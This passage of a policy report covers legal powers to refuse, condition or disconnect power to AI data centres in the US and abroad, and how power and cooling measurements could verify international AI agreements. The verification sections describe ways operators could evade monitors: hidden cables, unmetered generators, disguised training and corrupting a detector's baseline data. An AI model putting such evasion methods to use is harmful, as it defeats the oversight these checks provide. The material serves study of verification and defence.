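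Privacy matters most for customer records, since a cloud company's clients may include hospitals, newspapers and foreign governments. Heim and colleagues reply that a provider can measure a customer's computing without reading its data, and that a high reporting threshold would exempt nearly everyone. In the example above, a customer who rented 100 chips instead of 50,000 would need about 16 years to reach 10²⁶ operations. That is a good answer for small customers, but foreign governments may not want American companies to report their computing to Washington, however little detail the reports contain.

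## Who can refuse, condition or cut the power?

Several bodies that receive these reports can also withhold something a campus needs, such as a permit or a grid connection. No American agency approves a data centre as a whole, and each agency can refuse only for reasons allowed by the laws that govern it.

### One campus and seven decisions

The table lists the main decisions on a hypothetical developer's plan to build a 1 GW campus on farmland in Ohio, with a 300 MW gas plant to power the first buildings. The last column is an interpretation of current law, because courts have hardly tested whether AI risk can justify a refusal.

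| Stage | Who decides | Grounds for refusal | Can AI risk count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land use | Township, county or city | Zoning, noise, traffic, local plans | Not openly, but councils have wide discretion |
| Air permit | Ohio Environmental Protection Agency | Emissions above legal limits | No |
| Water | The same agency and the local water utility | Polluted discharge, too little supply | No |
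| Grid connection | PJM and AEP Ohio | Incomplete application, unmet technical or payment terms | Only its electrical effects |
| Utility contract | AEP Ohio, under a tariff the state commission approves | Failure to meet the tariff's terms | No |
| On-site gas plant | Ohio Power Siting Board | Environmental harm, "public interest" | Untested, probably not |
| Operation | Utility, PJM and permitting agencies | Grid emergency, unpaid bills, broken permit terms | No |

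Elected councils have the most freedom to block a data centre. If the site is farmland that needs rezoning, the council can refuse, and courts usually uphold the refusal if a reasonable land-use concern supports it. A council member who fears AI could vote no and cite noise, but a council that openly objected to the models the site would train would be easier to sue.

A local refusal may change a data centre's design without stopping the project. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously not to annex the site of Project Blue, a planned data centre that needed annexation to get city water. The developer switched to a cooling system that uses far less water and continued the project outside the city limits. In December the state's utility regulator approved the project's power contract.

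Environmental permits give agencies less discretion. An agency normally has to grant a permit if the application meets the standards, so Ohio's environmental agency could demand cleaner turbines but not safety tests for AI models.

Grid operators have little power to turn customers away. In March 2026 FERC denied a complaint in which PJM's independent market monitor asked it to establish that PJM may refuse large customers it can't serve reliably. According to RTO Insider's *FERC Denies Monitor Complaint to Establish PJM Authority to Reject Large Loads* (2026), FERC found the monitor hadn't shown that PJM's rules were unlawful without that authority. If PJM has no clear right to refuse a customer for lack of power, it has even less basis to refuse one because of AI risk.

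FERC's discretion is limited too. In *NAACP v. Federal Power Commission* (1976), civil rights groups wanted FERC's predecessor to ban employment discrimination by the companies it regulated. The Supreme Court held that the agency's duty to serve the "public interest" covered only the purposes of its energy laws. The agency could consider discrimination that affected the companies' costs, for example, but could not ban discrimination in general. By the same reasoning, FERC may consider the power swings that AI training causes, but not the dangers of the trained model.

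The siting board applies a broader test, because Ohio law requires a new power plant to serve the public interest. The board has refused solar farms after local governments opposed them. An opponent of the campus could argue that the public interest includes AI risk, but the board would be judging the gas plant, not the computers it powers.

If the developer generated the whole gigawatt on site and never connected to the grid, PJM and AEP Ohio would have no say, but the local council, the environmental agency and the siting board still would.

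### What FERC ordered in June 2026

On 18 June 2026 FERC issued "show cause" orders to the six regional grid operators it regulates: PJM, the Midcontinent operator (MISO), the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), and those of New York, New England and California. Each had to justify its rules for large customers or propose better ones. The orders did not cover Texas because its grid is mostly outside FERC's jurisdiction.

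FERC acted under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act. Broadband Breakfast's *A California Utility, Its Grid Operator and Google on AI Power Demand* (2026) explains that this section lets FERC order new terms when it finds a tariff unjust and unreasonable. The law firm White & Case reports that FERC defined large loads as those above 50 MW that connect to lines of more than 69,000 volts.

The orders covered five topics: how operators study requests, who pays for upgrades, sites that share a location with a power plant, services for customers who can reduce their demand, and studies of generators near large loads. In its announcement, FERC said it wanted to deliver power faster, support national security, lead the global AI race and protect other customers' bills. The main purpose was to help data centres connect, and none of the five topics concerns what the customers compute.

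FERC could have claimed more authority. In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed it to write a single national rule for connecting loads of 20 MW or more, which it had historically not regulated. FERC instead issued six regional orders based on its established power over transmission, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* (2026). It also said it didn't intend to disrupt agreements customers and utilities had already negotiated, so a campus with a signed contract would avoid many of the changes.

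### What the grid operators proposed

The operators had 60 days to respond, but the orders allowed extensions of up to 90 days. Most replies arrived around 16 November. The law firm Holland & Knight compares the replies in *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026).

PJM's filing is the broadest, with a 12-month joint study of power plants and large customers. In June, the Spokesman-Review's *U.S. acts to accelerate power grid hook-ups for AI data centers* reported that FERC's orders aimed for requests to take 90 days, so PJM's study would take four times as long.

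PJM's registry of customers that use 50 MW or more at one location records each site's location, power supply and schedule for increasing demand. FERC approved the registry on 9 October, as T&D World reported, so the Taiwanese report was right that it had been approved. The November filing would also use the registry to set a baseline for each existing site, and PJM would have to study any increase above that baseline. A regulator with access to the registry could see that a site planned to grow from 600 MW to 1 GW, but not which chips it would add.

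PJM would offer three services to customers who agree to limit their use of the grid. The first lasts only until the utility completes its upgrades. The second, "firm contract demand", guarantees a fixed amount of grid power. Perkins Coie's *FERC Orders PJM To Revise Tariff To Accommodate Co-Located Load Arrangement* (2026) gives the example of a 1,000 MW site with 900 MW of its own generation that buys only 100 MW from the grid. The third, "non-firm contract demand", has no such guarantee.

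Customers on these services would have to show that they can reduce their use within five minutes of an instruction. PJM would suspend the service for 120 days after a customer's first failure to comply and end it after a second. These would be strong penalties for a site that depended on the grid, but the site in the example could lose its 100 MW and still run most of its computers on its own generation.

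SPP proposes a service that would cut a customer's grid supply to zero whenever the local electricity price rose above $25 per megawatt-hour. It would be available only where the network needed no upgrades. SPP would also cap other customers' share of upgrade costs at the lesser of $500,000 per megawatt and $25 million per connection point. The $25 million cap would apply above 50 MW, so a 1 GW campus with one connection point would pay any upgrade costs beyond $25 million.

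New York would offer guaranteed service, interruptible service, and a connection that takes no power from the grid. New England would require customers who want guaranteed service to bring new power supplies. FERC hasn't yet approved these plans. PJM wants its new services to take effect on 16 March 2027.

### Why PJM can't put data centres first in line for cuts

PJM had wanted stronger powers. In July, PJM (2026) told FERC that it might require large customers who hadn't brought enough supply to reduce their use before it cut anyone else's. This was part of the connect-and-manage plan that FERC rejected on 9 October. FERC objected that the plan might be discriminatory and might intrude on state authority (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*).

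PJM therefore can't choose to disconnect data centres before homes or hospitals. FERC commissioner David Rosner said data centres without critical functions should lose power before ordinary customers, but that state regulators must set the order, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*.

A rule that cut off only AI training would face the same objections and be harder to justify on reliability grounds. PJM can't see which sites are training models, and apart from its swings in power demand, training strains a power line about as much per megawatt as any other use. A state could write such a rule for its own utilities, but it would need a law allowing utilities to treat customers differently based on what they compute.

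The three services in PJM's November filing have a stronger legal basis because FERC ordered PJM to create them for sites beside power plants. They also require the customer's agreement.

### The Texas pause

Texas used a broader power on 3 August 2026, when Governor Greg Abbott ordered the Public Utility Commission of Texas and ERCOT to audit every data centre seeking a grid connection before any could move forward. The state would deny a connection to any project that didn't comply, according to *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026).

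ERCOT responded the same day by pausing its first joint study of large customers and its approvals for data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more to switch on. McEntush reports that 17 data centres had already completed every other step ERCOT required. The pause didn't disconnect sites already running.

Abbott gave reasons unrelated to AI safety. He cited affordable energy, a reliable grid and water for communities, Texas Standard reported. In his letter, he also said that some data centres had failed to answer a required survey on water and power use (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026). In June he had already told regulators to make data centres pay for their own grid infrastructure (*Governor Abbott Directs PUC And ERCOT To Shield Texans*, 2026).

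On 21 September Abbott added a second pause, telling the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality to stop issuing permits for data centres until ERCOT finished its audit. The commission issues permits for air pollution and for rainwater runoff from building sites. Two campaign groups, Public Citizen and FracTracker Alliance, noticed that it was still clearing some data centre construction permits after the order, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. The commission suspended those permits and then shut down its entire electronic filing system, which meant staff had to review applications on paper.

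Kern, citing the campaigners' findings, reports that within days of the September letter the agency had also mailed preliminary approvals for three gas-fired power projects meant to supply data centres. The governor's office replied that the state had approved no permits. A freeze on "data centre permits" is hard to apply consistently when one company can build the data centre and another can own the power plant.

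Only the permit pause has ended. The governor's office told the environmental agency on 13 November that ERCOT had finished gathering information about effects on communities, and the agency resumed normal reviews by 16 November. One of its first approvals was an air permit for a $24 billion SpaceX data centre at Starbase, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. According to The National Law Review, ERCOT had not publicly lifted the grid pause by 28 November. Its two audit reports are due on 10 December, and the utility commission is scheduled to discuss them on 17 December.

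The pause could resume in another form. Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who promised an immediate moratorium that would last until legislators passed stricter rules. She takes office on 19 January 2027.

Texas stopped new connections within a day, without first proving that any particular project was harmful. But the order treated ready projects like speculative ones. Carnegie Endowment researchers estimate in *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) that a three-month delay costs a typical 100 MW American AI data centre $178 million over its life. Scaled up tenfold to a gigawatt, that is about $1.8 billion, six times the cost per gigawatt implied by BloombergNEF's estimate for the Texas pause. Most of the delayed projects in Texas were far from ready, so a campus that was about to switch on would lose much more than BloombergNEF's average.

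### Texas curtailment rules and the Freestone campus

Texas also has permanent rules for reducing large customers' use. Senate Bill 6 requires new large customers to accept disconnection during a grid emergency. The state's utility commission can set further conditions when a data centre wants to take power from an existing plant beside it, because that power would otherwise serve other customers.

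In May 2026 the commission granted this approval for CyrusOne's 760 MW Freestone campus, beside a Constellation gas plant, on condition that the campus can reduce its power use or switch to backup power within 30 minutes of a call from ERCOT, McEntush reports. Two Crusoe data centres beside a wind farm in Armstrong County received the same condition. The second data centre must also be able to shed its entire load, so together the two could cut nearly twice as much demand as the wind farm can supply.

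The operator at Freestone could meet the condition without pausing any computing if it had enough backup generation. The rule protects the grid by limiting the power the campus takes from other customers. A rule meant to stop training would also have to cover the backup generators.

Still, the grid rules require equipment and procedures that an AI regulator could use if it had a legal ground for ordering sites to reduce demand. A site that can reduce its demand by several hundred megawatts within minutes can do so whatever the reason for the order. According to Broadband Breakfast, Norris, of Google, says the company can reduce demand at its American data centres by about a gigawatt, mostly by delaying or moving training.

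### Moratorium proposals

Local governments have already used moratoria. In August 2025, St. Charles, Missouri, stopped accepting data centre applications for a year, after residents objected to a secretive project near the city's water wells. Such a moratorium needs only a council vote and can take effect within weeks, but the developer can look for land in the next county.

A statewide ban would leave developers with fewer alternative sites. In April 2026 Maine's legislature passed a moratorium on new data centres of 20 MW or more, which would have lasted until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it, saying that it should have exempted a project at a former paper mill in the town of Jay. The moratorium's supporters were concerned mainly with electricity bills, the grid and the environment.

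Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill in March 2026 that would stop construction of AI data centres until Congress passes national safeguards. Their reasons included AI safety as well as jobs, electricity bills and the environment. The bill will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

If Congress passed such a law, AI risk would become a lawful reason to refuse construction anywhere in the country. The law would be a crude way to limit dangerous training, because companies could keep using existing sites, and new chips there would do more computing with the same power. It would also stop construction of data centres that only run finished models.

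### Singapore and Ireland

Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because it was concerned about how much land and electricity they used. Data centres consumed about 7% of the country's electricity in 2020. When Singapore lifted the pause in 2022, it invited companies to compete for a limited amount of capacity instead of returning to approving projects one by one. It required a PUE of 1.3 or less and judged what each project would add to the economy.

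In July 2023 Singapore provisionally awarded about 80 MW, or about 8% of what a gigawatt campus needs, to Equinix, GDS, Microsoft, and a partnership between AirTrunk and ByteDance. In 2024 the government announced plans for at least another 300 MW.

When power is scarce, a government can choose among projects, as Singapore did. An official with 80 MW to allocate must compare bidders, and can consider more than their electricity use. If the law allowed it, a competition could give points for secure handling of AI models or access for outside inspectors. Singapore selected on efficiency and economic value instead. A country with plenty of power and land would find it harder to justify such a competition.

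Ireland also singles out data centres, which used 22% of its metered electricity in 2024. In 2021 its energy regulator told the grid companies to consider three things before connecting one: whether the local network was short of capacity, whether the site could bring its own generation or storage, and whether it could reduce demand when asked. These criteria effectively stopped most new connections around Dublin.

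The regulator's December 2025 policy allows new data centres to connect again, with conditions. A large new data centre must provide generation or storage on site or nearby, and must eventually match 80% of its annual use with electricity from new Irish renewable projects. Ireland's rules are meant to serve grid security and climate goals, but they also show that a national regulator can lawfully treat data centres as a separate class, which FERC was reluctant to let PJM do.

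### Conditions on federal land and exported chips

The United States came closest to tying power to AI safety in January 2025. Six days before leaving office, President Biden signed Executive Order 14141, which directed the Defense and Energy departments each to find at least three federal sites for "frontier AI data centers", meaning data centers able to develop models near or beyond the state of the art.

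Developers would lease the land and pay the full cost of building. The order attached several conditions:

- They had to bring enough new clean power to cover the site's needs.
- They had to meet security standards for their buildings, networks and supply chains, and protect "model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model.
- They had to cooperate with government evaluations of the national security risks of models developed there.

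The government could set these terms without a new law because it owned the land. In return, it offered developers sites and faster permits. An air agency is in a weaker position because it can't add conditions about model testing to a turbine permit.

The order was also easy to replace. President Trump's Executive Order 14318 of 23 July 2025 revoked it before any campus could be built under its terms. The new order still offers federal land and faster environmental reviews to AI projects that add more than 100 MW of demand, but it leaves out the requirements for clean power and model evaluations. A later president could restore those requirements for new leases, but changing signed leases would be harder.

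These conditions would apply only to developers who want federal land. None of the five largest operating sites is on federal land, but the planned Piketon campus is at a former federal uranium-enrichment site, so lease terms could matter for at least one very large project.

More generally, a government can attach conditions to a process it can speed up. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a six-month delay costs a 100 MW site $353 million, and propose faster reviews for developers who meet criteria such as using clean energy or paying for grid upgrades. They argue that governments have "significant flexibility" over these bargains if they can actually shorten the wait. The criteria could also include security standards or model evaluations. A developer who already had power from on-site turbines would have little reason to accept these conditions.

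Export licences let the United States set conditions for campuses whose electricity it doesn't control. A group led by the Emirati company G42 is building a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 GW, but the group needs American permission to import advanced AI chips. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips, on condition that they met strict security and reporting requirements.

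At about 2.28 kW per chip, including overheads, each authorisation would support

35,000 × 2.28 kW ≈ 80 MW

of IT power. A full gigawatt campus with 833 MW of IT power would need about 365,000 such chips, more than ten times as many. The department can therefore review a large project several times as it grows, and withhold the next licence if the owner breaks the terms. The law behind the licences covers national security and foreign policy. Officials have used it mainly to keep chips and computing away from China, but it is broad enough to support some conditions about dangerous uses of AI.

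Of these adopted measures, only Biden's order had AI safety among its main stated reasons, and even that order was meant to speed up data centre construction. The export licences were for national security. FERC, PJM, Texas, Singapore and Ireland acted on some mix of concerns about grid reliability, cost, water, land, climate and economic growth. Among the moratorium proposals, the federal bill cited AI safety, while those in Maine and Texas came mainly from local and energy concerns.

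### Refusing, attaching conditions and disconnecting

These three powers work at different times in a project, and the same authority may have one without the others.

| Power | Speed | Legal basis today | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse a new site | A general pause can begin in a day; a reasoned refusal takes months | Land, pollution and grid rules; rarely AI risk | Delays projects that pose no danger |
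| Attach conditions | Takes effect with the permit, lease or licence | Strongest for public land and chip exports | Small if developers know the terms before they buy |
| Disconnect a running site | Seconds to 30 minutes | Emergencies, unpaid bills and broken permit terms | Stops every user, and may disturb the grid |

Refusing to supply power does the least damage before a company has ordered chips and built the campus. Refusal is also least precise at that stage, because officials must decide years before anyone knows which models the site will train. The developer may still build elsewhere or generate its own power.

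An official can deal with that uncertainty by attaching conditions to a lease or licence. These could allow any lawful computing but require the operator to report training runs above a certain size, or admit an inspector. The official has to set the terms before giving approval, since a developer with a running site has little reason to accept new ones. Someone also has to check compliance, and a grid operator or air agency doesn't have the skills to do that for computing.

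Cutting the power is the fastest of the three options, but it has the least support in American law as a response to dangerous AI. The Energy Department can order emergency changes to the power supply, but it uses this authority to prevent blackouts. From 13 to 16 October 2026, for example, it authorised PJM to call on backup generation as a last resort. Shutting down a campus because of what it was computing would almost certainly need a new law, or a reading of emergency powers that companies would challenge in court.

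Cutting the grid supply might not stop the computers, because a campus could keep running on batteries, backup generators or its own gas plant. An effective shutdown order would have to cover these sources as well, or require the operator to stop the computing job.

A sudden disconnection could also harm people who have nothing to do with the site. McEntush reports that under some conditions the Texas grid can safely lose only about 3.2 GW of demand at once. Cutting off four fully loaded gigawatt campuses simultaneously would exceed that limit. Officials could avoid this by reducing each site's power over several minutes, which would also give operators time to save their work and keep essential services running. But this requires the operator's cooperation unless the utility can reduce the supply remotely in stages.

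## How could power and cooling help verify an agreement on AI?

Governments find violations hardest to detect at sites in other countries, whose own governments may be helping to hide them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) studies how states could check each other's compliance with rules on large-scale AI, meaning work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months. Organisations would declare their large computing clusters and what they run on them. A verifier, perhaps another government or an international body, would check the declarations.

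Baker and colleagues divide the checking into four tasks, and power and cooling help with some much more than others.

| Task | Question | What power and cooling can add |
|---|---|---|
| Check declared work | Did the operator really run the jobs it declared? | Some support, if the power pattern fits the job |
| Check compliance | Do the declared models, data and code follow the rules? | Nothing |
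| Account for known sites | Did declared sites also do undeclared work? | A rough measure of how much the chips did in total |
| Look for undeclared sites | Does anyone have a hidden cluster? | Leads for inspectors, such as unusual heat or electricity use |

They describe six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle complete all four tasks. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The sensors would have to be combined with trusted computers that re-run samples of the declared work. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies.

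Baker and colleagues don't count satellite images as a layer. They treat a method as supplementary if it can't complete any of the tasks or if a state could clearly get around it, and a state could hide from satellites by building a data centre underground, under water or inside what looks like another kind of building. Images can still make cheating harder, though. A state that built under water to avoid them might have to hire one of the few companies with experience of such projects, and their employees could report it.

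Electricity records have similar weaknesses. Five of the eight proposals for international AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would use power consumption to look for hidden sites. But a state that is hiding a data centre may control the utilities that provide the records, and a site with its own generators may not appear in those records.

### Accounting for a site's electricity

Power readings are most useful at known sites, for compute accounting: checking that the declared uses add up to all the computing the site could have done. With power meters, it would work roughly like this:

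1. The operator declares each job, including its code, its data and the chips it used.
2. The verifier re-runs random samples of the work on computers it trusts, to check that the operator really did it.
3. The verifier calculates how much power the declared jobs should have drawn.
4. Tamper-resistant meters record how much power the chips actually drew.
5. The verifier subtracts the expected power from the measured power. The remainder is either error or undeclared computing.

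Suppose that a site has 100 MW of IT power and the verifier can explain its use to within 5%. (The 5% is an assumption for the sake of the example.) That leaves 5 MW unexplained, enough for about 2,400 GB200 chips with their overheads. At 40% utilisation, in a year they could do

2,400 × 5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations.

| Site's IT power | Unexplained at 5% | GB200 chips | Operations in a year | Time to do 10²⁶ |
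|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 5 MW | 2,400 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 8 months |
| 1,000 MW | 50 MW | 24,000 | 1.5 × 10²⁷ | 24 days |

The operator could use chips it had already declared, so counting them wouldn't reveal the hidden work. With the same 5% error, the operator of the larger site could hide a training run the size of Grok 4's in about four months. To keep unexplained computing there below 10²⁶ operations a year, the verifier would need to reduce the error to about 0.3%.

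### Why power doesn't translate neatly into computing

Better meters alone wouldn't achieve that. Baker and colleagues write that nobody has a simple way to work out how fast an AI chip is computing from outside measurements. A chip's utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job and the software. Chips also sometimes repeat a calculation because that is quicker than fetching the stored result, which uses power without advancing the job. The weather also affects computing speed, which Meta found varied by 1–2% with the time of day when it trained its Llama 3 model.

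Baker and colleagues set out three ways to do the accounting, each with an unsolved problem. The simplest is to count the hours chips are active and compare them with the hours the declared work should have taken. A training run of 10²⁶ operations on GB200 chips takes about 14 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation, but only 11 million at 50%. If the verifier assumes 40%, an operator who secretly reaches 50% has almost 3 million chip-hours available for undeclared work. Assuming 50% instead would make an honest operator who reaches only 40% appear to have used those hours for undeclared work. Baker and colleagues suggest assuming high utilisation and helping honest operators to reach it.

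Another way to verify an agreement is to estimate the number of operations from the energy used. The energy per operation depends on the type of job, so one reading may be consistent with several amounts of computing. The verifier could also compare the detailed pattern of power use with the pattern expected from each declared job. However, an operator might be able to finish a job on fewer chips while reproducing its usual pattern, and researchers don't yet know how practical that would be.

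The verifier also has to decide where to put the meters. A few standard meters could measure a whole data centre, but the verifier would have to subtract the power used by cooling and other equipment. Measuring each chip separately would be more precise, but it might require redesigning the servers and installing millions of sensors across the industry.

An operator could also bypass the meters with a hidden cable or an unmetered generator. Inspectors would have to look for these, and Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the meter readings with the site's cooling equipment and heat output. If a site reported 50 MW but steadily released 70 MW of heat, the operator would have to explain the difference.

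### How much work can hide behind an honest reading?

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculate how much computation an operator could hide from a perfect meter. They assume the declared work took place, so the uncertainty comes mainly from the energy each operation takes. This varies with the numbers being multiplied, their precision, where the chip stores them and the chip's voltage. The operator controls these factors, and an outside meter does not show them.

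A cheating operator would do the declared work as cheaply as possible and spend the energy saved on hidden work. Leaving aside changes in idle power and other overheads, the limit is

hidden operations ≤ (highest plausible energy for the declared work − energy it really used) ÷ energy per hidden operation.

If the declared work could plausibly use 100 units of energy but the operator does it with 80, 20 units are left for hidden work. If each hidden operation uses half as much energy as the average declared operation would at the 100-unit level, those 20 units are enough for 40% as many operations as the operator declared. The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free.

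Kimpson and colleagues measured these quantities on NVIDIA's A100, an older GPU. In the worst case, the power readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's full capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because it is relative to capacity in the declared type of arithmetic, and hidden work can use a faster, less precise type. The 1.16 figure is a cautious upper limit, but they also found a schedule that hid work equal to at least 0.41 of capacity without increasing total energy use. Adding the strictest set of other checks, including re-running the declared work under the same operating conditions, reduced the upper limit to 0.059.

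So the 5% error in the example is close to the best case, and power readings would reach it only with a lot of help. The limit of 0.059 is also a share of peak capacity, not adjusted for utilisation. If that limit held for GB200 chips at the 100 MW site, the hidden work could reach about 4.5 × 10²⁶ operations a year, three times the table's figure.

### Recognising training from its electrical pattern

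Power readings seem better at revealing what kind of work a chip is doing. In Kimpson (2026), *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, the verifier records the current one GPU draws while it does permitted work, either running a finished model or sitting idle. Software learns those patterns and later raises an alarm when the current looks different, so it needs no examples of forbidden training.

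Kimpson tested this on an NVIDIA H200 with 23.4 hours of recordings. The software flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with permitted work, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

If every chip at the 100 MW site produced false alarms at that rate, there would be about 5,400 an hour. That rate is uncertain because it is based on a single false alarm, and a verifier could ignore isolated alarms because a large training run would trigger alarms on many chips at once. But nobody has shown that the method works at this scale. The test used a single GPU and a very small model, and Kimpson did not test whether an operator could adjust a disguise until the alarms stopped.

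The recordings of permitted work are another weak point, because the verifier makes them on the operator's own chips. In one test, Kimpson added 18 periods of training to the 340 periods of permitted work that set the alarm level. The monitor then missed all the training in one disguised run and still raised no alarm on permitted work. It also still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training, so the verifier would not detect the corruption by running some ordinary training and waiting for the alarm.

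Software that learns from examples of both training and permitted work has a different weakness, which is that it can miss disguised training. Kimpson reports that a classifier by Gargiulo and Kulp identified training with 97% accuracy on unfamiliar families of models, but caught only 48–88% of training disguised in one particular way. An additional test raised that detection rate to at least 98%. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), which appears to describe the same experiments, used 930 genuine and 680 adversarial recordings. Another classifier, by Rahman and Tajdari, had 98% accuracy across nine types of GPU but caught only 43% of training that used one disguise.

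All three methods measure individual GPUs. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) instead models a meter for a whole facility, with power supplies, distribution equipment and perhaps storage between the chips and the meter. Batteries that smooth the site's demand would presumably make training harder to recognise from the meter's readings.

### Monitored sites and verified shutdown

Some proposals rely less on interpreting power readings. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues, would gather AI chips into monitored facilities. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and start monitoring at the computing speed of 16 H100 chips.

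Power and cooling measurements can't enforce limits that low on their own. Sixteen H100s draw about 20 kW including overheads, which is a small fraction of what one modern AI rack uses and far too little to detect from outside. At the 100 MW site in the earlier example, chips drawing the unexplained 5 MW could do 10²⁴ operations in less than two and a half days. The agreement therefore combines power measurements with cameras, inspectors who have continuing access to the chips, and re-runs of declared work.

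If these checks can't provide enough assurance, the operator has to switch the equipment off, and the verifier continuously checks that it stays off. This is much easier than judging what a busy site is doing. The chips should draw no power, so the verifier doesn't need to know how efficiently they work. Warm cooling water or spinning fans would be a reason to inspect. A meter for the whole building wouldn't be enough, because the power used by lighting and security equipment could conceal a 20 kW cluster. The verifier would need to meter the circuits that feed the chips, or confirm that those circuits are disconnected.

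Koopmanschap and Barten expect complete shutdown to remain reliable even if other methods fail, because the operator can cut power to all the chips in a facility from a single point. A shutdown from that point would have to disconnect the batteries and backup generators as well as the grid.

Under the same agreement, domestic authorities or an international team would inspect any building that used an unusually large amount of electricity. Once inside, they could easily see whether it was a data centre. Inspectors could also check samples of chip sales records for undeclared chips.

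### What works today

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judge that inspectors could start work immediately if states let them in, counting the chips in each data centre and installing cameras to check that none are removed. Most of the other methods in the paper would need years of research first. Scher and Thiergart think it would probably be difficult to classify a chip's work from its power use if a state was trying to deceive the verifier, though temporary access to the code might make it feasible. Kimpson's results are a reason to be more optimistic about classifying the work of single chips, but a much weaker one for whole data centres.

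| Method | State of development | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images of large known sites | In regular use | Epoch AI |
| Inspections, chip counts and cameras | Usable now, with the state's permission | Scher and Thiergart |
| Recognising training from a GPU's current | Tested on one GPU | Kimpson |
| Limiting hidden work from energy use | Measured on A100s; weak without other checks | Kimpson and colleagues |
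| Recognising training from a facility meter | Modelled | *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* |
| Re-running work on computers both sides trust | Needs new secure clusters and better tests for faked work | Baker and colleagues |
| Tamper-proof server enclosures | Still to be designed | Baker and colleagues |

Governments have done some practical work on other parts of verification. The UK AI Security Institute ran a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, which builds privacy software, to test AI models without exposing confidential information. Such tests help check whether a declared model follows the rules, but a power meter would still be needed to show whether the same chips had done anything else. Funding has been small for an industry of this size. Baker and colleagues report $4.1 million of grants in 2024 for one family of monitoring devices, while a gigawatt of AI computing costs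 about $38 billion.

### The comparison with nuclear inspections

Baker and colleagues adapted their four tasks from the approach of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries' nuclear declarations are correct and complete. They also borrow some of its practices. IAEA inspectors visit facilities during construction to look for hidden rooms or pipes, and AI inspectors could do the same for hidden rooms and power cables. AI inspectors could also read the meters on site under the owner's supervision, as IAEA inspectors read their instruments, so the meters would never need to send data out of the building.

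The comparison is limited because nuclear inspectors have had decades to refine their methods, while governments have paid close attention to advanced AI only since about 2023. Baker and colleagues also note that finding a data centre does not show how it is used. Because chips and algorithms keep improving, they think a verification system probably couldn't prevent a particular amount of computing forever, but that it could give governments time to understand the newest AI systems and prepare defences before others can build those systems.

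### Protecting secrets and preventing abuse

Precise sensors can reveal more than the verifier needs. Kimpson and colleagues cite research in which observers worked out the design of an AI model from a GPU's magnetic field. A meter on a whole building reveals much less, and Scher and colleagues consider electricity data easier to share than most intelligence. But the building meter also has larger errors, which make its readings less useful for compute accounting.

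Baker and colleagues propose several safeguards. Both sides would agree on one simple, public design for the sensors, and the operator could scan them and take a random sample apart to look for spying equipment. Trusted computers would analyse the readings, and in the strictest version the verifier would receive only a yes or no on whether the site had complied. The system would cover only those with thousands of AI chips or more.

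A yes-or-no answer protects secrets well, but it gives an honest operator little information with which to contest a false alarm. The verifier would first ask for an explanation, then investigate the site more closely, and only then ask for more intrusive checks. In an extreme case, it could demand that the operator turn off some or all of its clusters during the investigation. Equipment loses about $14 million in value a day for each gigawatt of IT power, so a ten-day pause would cost a gigawatt site about $140 million. A government could abuse such demands to slow down a rival, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

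## Can training be split across sites or moved abroad when power is short?

A company that can't get a gigawatt in one place can divide a training run among several smaller sites or build in a country with power to spare. Both options weaken any control that depends on a single site or a single government.

### Why training favours one place

A model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In each training step, the chips process a batch of data, work out how every parameter should change, and combine their results before the next step starts. Chips that share a calculation also exchange data many times within a step, over the fast links inside a rack or building.

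Only the exchange at the end of each step can easily cross a long distance. Each site holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch, and then the sites combine their updates. For a model with a trillion parameters and 16-bit updates, each site has to send

10¹² × 16 bits = 1.6 × 10¹³ bits,

or 2 terabytes. A link that carries 10 terabits a second would need 1.6 seconds. If each step takes 30 seconds of computing and the chips wait during the exchange, training slows by about 5%. Software can hide some of this delay by sending the first results while the chips are still working on the rest.

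An ordinary internet connection is far too slow for this. The same exchange would take 27 minutes over a good business connection (10 gigabits a second) and about three days at a typical home upload speed (60 megabits a second). Distance matters much less, since a signal crosses 1,000 km of optical fibre in about five thousandths of a second.

Training runs with shorter steps need faster links between sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* works through a 10 GW training run whose steps last only 4.8 seconds. With steps that short, the 10-terabit link would slow training of the trillion-parameter model by a third, and limiting the delay to 5% would require about 67 terabits a second.

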